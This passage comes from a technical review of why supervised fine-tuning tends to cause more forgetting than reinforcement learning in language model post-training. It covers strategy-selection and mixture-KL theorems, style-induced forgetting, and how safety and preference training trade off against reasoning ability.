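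Cheng and colleagues explain this with a simplified model that first chooses a strategy and then carries it out. RL restricts the original choice to strategies that the training problems favor. If S is the set of favored strategies and M the set that work on another task, the probability of choosing a working strategy becomes

π₀(S and M) / π₀(S)

Suppose that on some task the original model chooses strategy A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%, and that training eliminates C while keeping the ratio of A to B the same. Success then rises from 50% to 62.5% if only A works on that task, but falls from 20% to zero if only C works. The KL from the original model is log(1/0.8) ≈ 0.22 in both cases, so distance alone can't determine whether a model improves or forgets.

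Under SFT, the model keeps only the strategies in the demonstrations, so it can lose a correct strategy that the teacher never used. The analysis assumes that training changes only how the model combines fixed features, that the features of different training prompts don't overlap, and that training runs to convergence. It doesn't show how quickly this would happen in a real model.

### Models with an old mode and a new mode

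The standard mathematical argument for RL treats what a model knows as a mixture of two distributions. Let p_old represent earlier abilities and p_new the new task. The ideal result keeps a share α of the old distribution:

p_α = α p_old + (1 − α) p_new

The model in training has the same form, with an adjustable share β. SFT minimizes forward KL, KL(data ‖ model), while RL with a KL penalty minimizes reverse KL, KL(model ‖ target). As with penalties, one might expect forward KL to preserve more.

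In Chen and colleagues' simulations, forward KL caused less forgetting than reverse KL only when the model was very simple. They first trained a single bell curve that started on the old distribution. By the time it covered 90% of the new distribution, its overlap with the old one had fallen by 64 points under forward KL and 70 under reverse KL. They then gave the model two bell curves, one already on the old distribution and another free to move. For the same gain, overlap with the old distribution fell by 12 points under forward KL and hardly at all under reverse KL. When the new distribution was further from the free curve, reverse KL began to cause forgetting as well.

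In March 2026, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, proved several results for this kind of mixture. Suppose the model already represents both distributions perfectly and only β can change. If the two don't overlap, the SFT loss on new data alone is

KL(p_new ‖ model) = log( 1/(1 − β) )

This is about 1.39 at β = 0.75, 0.69 at β = 0.5 and zero only at β = 0. Training therefore drives the old share to zero even though the model represents the old distribution perfectly. The same happens when the distributions overlap, unless they are identical. If replayed data from the old distribution makes up a fraction λ of the training data, the best share is β = λ.

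For reverse KL, the best share is β = α. If the old distribution is already correct, there is also very little pressure to distort it. For normal distributions with equal variance and means δ standard deviations apart, the bound on that pressure shrinks roughly as exp(−δ²/8).

The comparison is less favorable to RL than it sounds, because Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan give the two methods different targets. SFT trains only on new data, while the RL target already contains the old distribution in the right proportion. If SFT trained on that same mixture, it would also end at β = α. A KL penalty can justify the RL target, since the best model under the penalty still gives some probability to every output the original model could produce. But Shenfeld and colleagues used no KL penalty, and Chen and colleagues found the penalty mostly unnecessary, so the theorem can't explain why those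 RL runs forgot so little.

The mixture model also has no prompts. In it, 10% replay leaves the old distribution with a 10% share, however large that share was before. Real language models forget much less. In one of the replay experiments, replaying 1% of earlier answers removed most of the forgetting. A language model has a separate output distribution for every prompt, so learning to refuse a dangerous request doesn't directly take probability away from translation. The mixture better describes spurious forgetting, in which a model mistakes an old task for the new one.

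### Forgetting caused by a teacher's style

*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (Liang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a setting that includes prompts and in which old and new tasks follow the same rule. The correct answer to each prompt has one meaning, but the model can express it in several ways, such as "4" or "four". SFT teaches the model which expression the teacher prefers, whereas RL rewards every correct expression equally.

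A preference for one expression over its synonym can change the meaning of a model's answer, because the model outputs the highest-scoring expression. Suppose the correct answer to an old prompt is "no", and the model scores both "no" and "nope" at 1.2 and both "yes" and "yeah" at 1.0. A teacher on the new task always says "yes" instead of "yeah", but uses "no" and "nope" equally. If training on the teacher's answers raises "yes" by 0.5 and lowers "yeah" by 0.5 on the old prompt, the average score for a positive answer stays the same, but "yes" now scores 1.5 and the model gives the wrong answer.

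Liang and colleagues prove that SFT causes errors on the old task in this way for at least a limited period of training, while RL causes none. The proof assumes a linear model that starts with perfect accuracy and no preference between expressions. It also assumes that the new prompts differ on average from a neutral center, and that the teacher's style is more uniform for one meaning than for the other. The theorem ignores random variation between training examples.

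The last condition resembles safety data in which every refusal uses the same words but helpful answers vary. The theory therefore offers one explanation for Xie and colleagues' finding that rewriting DirectRefusal examples in the model's own words prevented most of the reasoning loss. But rewriting doesn't always help. When Padmanabhan and colleagues had each model paraphrase the new documents before SFT, this generally didn't reduce forgetting. Qwen3 8B scored 75.5% on instruction following after ordinary fine-tuning on the news articles and only 49.9% after training on paraphrases. A rigid style probably caused much more of the forgetting with DirectRefusal than with the news articles.

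### Relevance to preference and safety training

Most of these experiments reward answers that a program can check. Once a model answers correctly, training changes it little, because all correct answers earn the same reward. Preference training uses a learned reward that nearly always rates some response above the current one, so the model can keep changing throughout training. The proof that RL finds the closest correct model doesn't cover preference training.

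On-policy training can cause large losses. InstructGPT's scores on SQuADv2 and French translation fell further during PPO than during SFT, even though PPO sampled responses from the current model and included a KL penalty. DPO is harder to classify because it often trains on fixed responses. Thede and colleagues found much less forgetting with DPO than with SFT on legal data, whereas SimPO caused about as much forgetting as SFT in the chemistry experiment.

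RL also has an advantage over SFT in safety training of reasoning models, but a smaller one than in the results on mathematics and general knowledge. In the SAVeR² comparison, models lost 0.2 to 3.8 points less reasoning ability under RL with a single safety reward than under SFT on STAR-1, but the two larger models also gained less safety from RL. *Beyond SFT* (2025) also reports a better balance between safety and reasoning with RL. Fu and colleagues argue that SFT on a fixed dataset of safe responses can cause a safety tax even when the model wrote the responses itself, which fits the poor results of self-SFT.

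KL on the new task is also less useful for safety training, because the training is meant to change how the original model usually answers harmful requests. Suppose a model refuses 1% of harmful requests before training and 99% afterwards. If we count only whether it refuses, KL(original ‖ trained) is about 4.5. If training raises the refusal rate to 99.9% instead, the KL is about 6.8, even if the model behaves exactly as before on every other prompt. A high KL on harmful requests may therefore mean only that safety training worked. Measuring KL on harmless prompts would avoid this problem, but the developer would have to choose prompts that represent the abilities at risk. KL on those prompts may also rank methods incorrectly, since Rojas Nunez and colleagues found a larger KL on old tasks in the model that had forgotten less.
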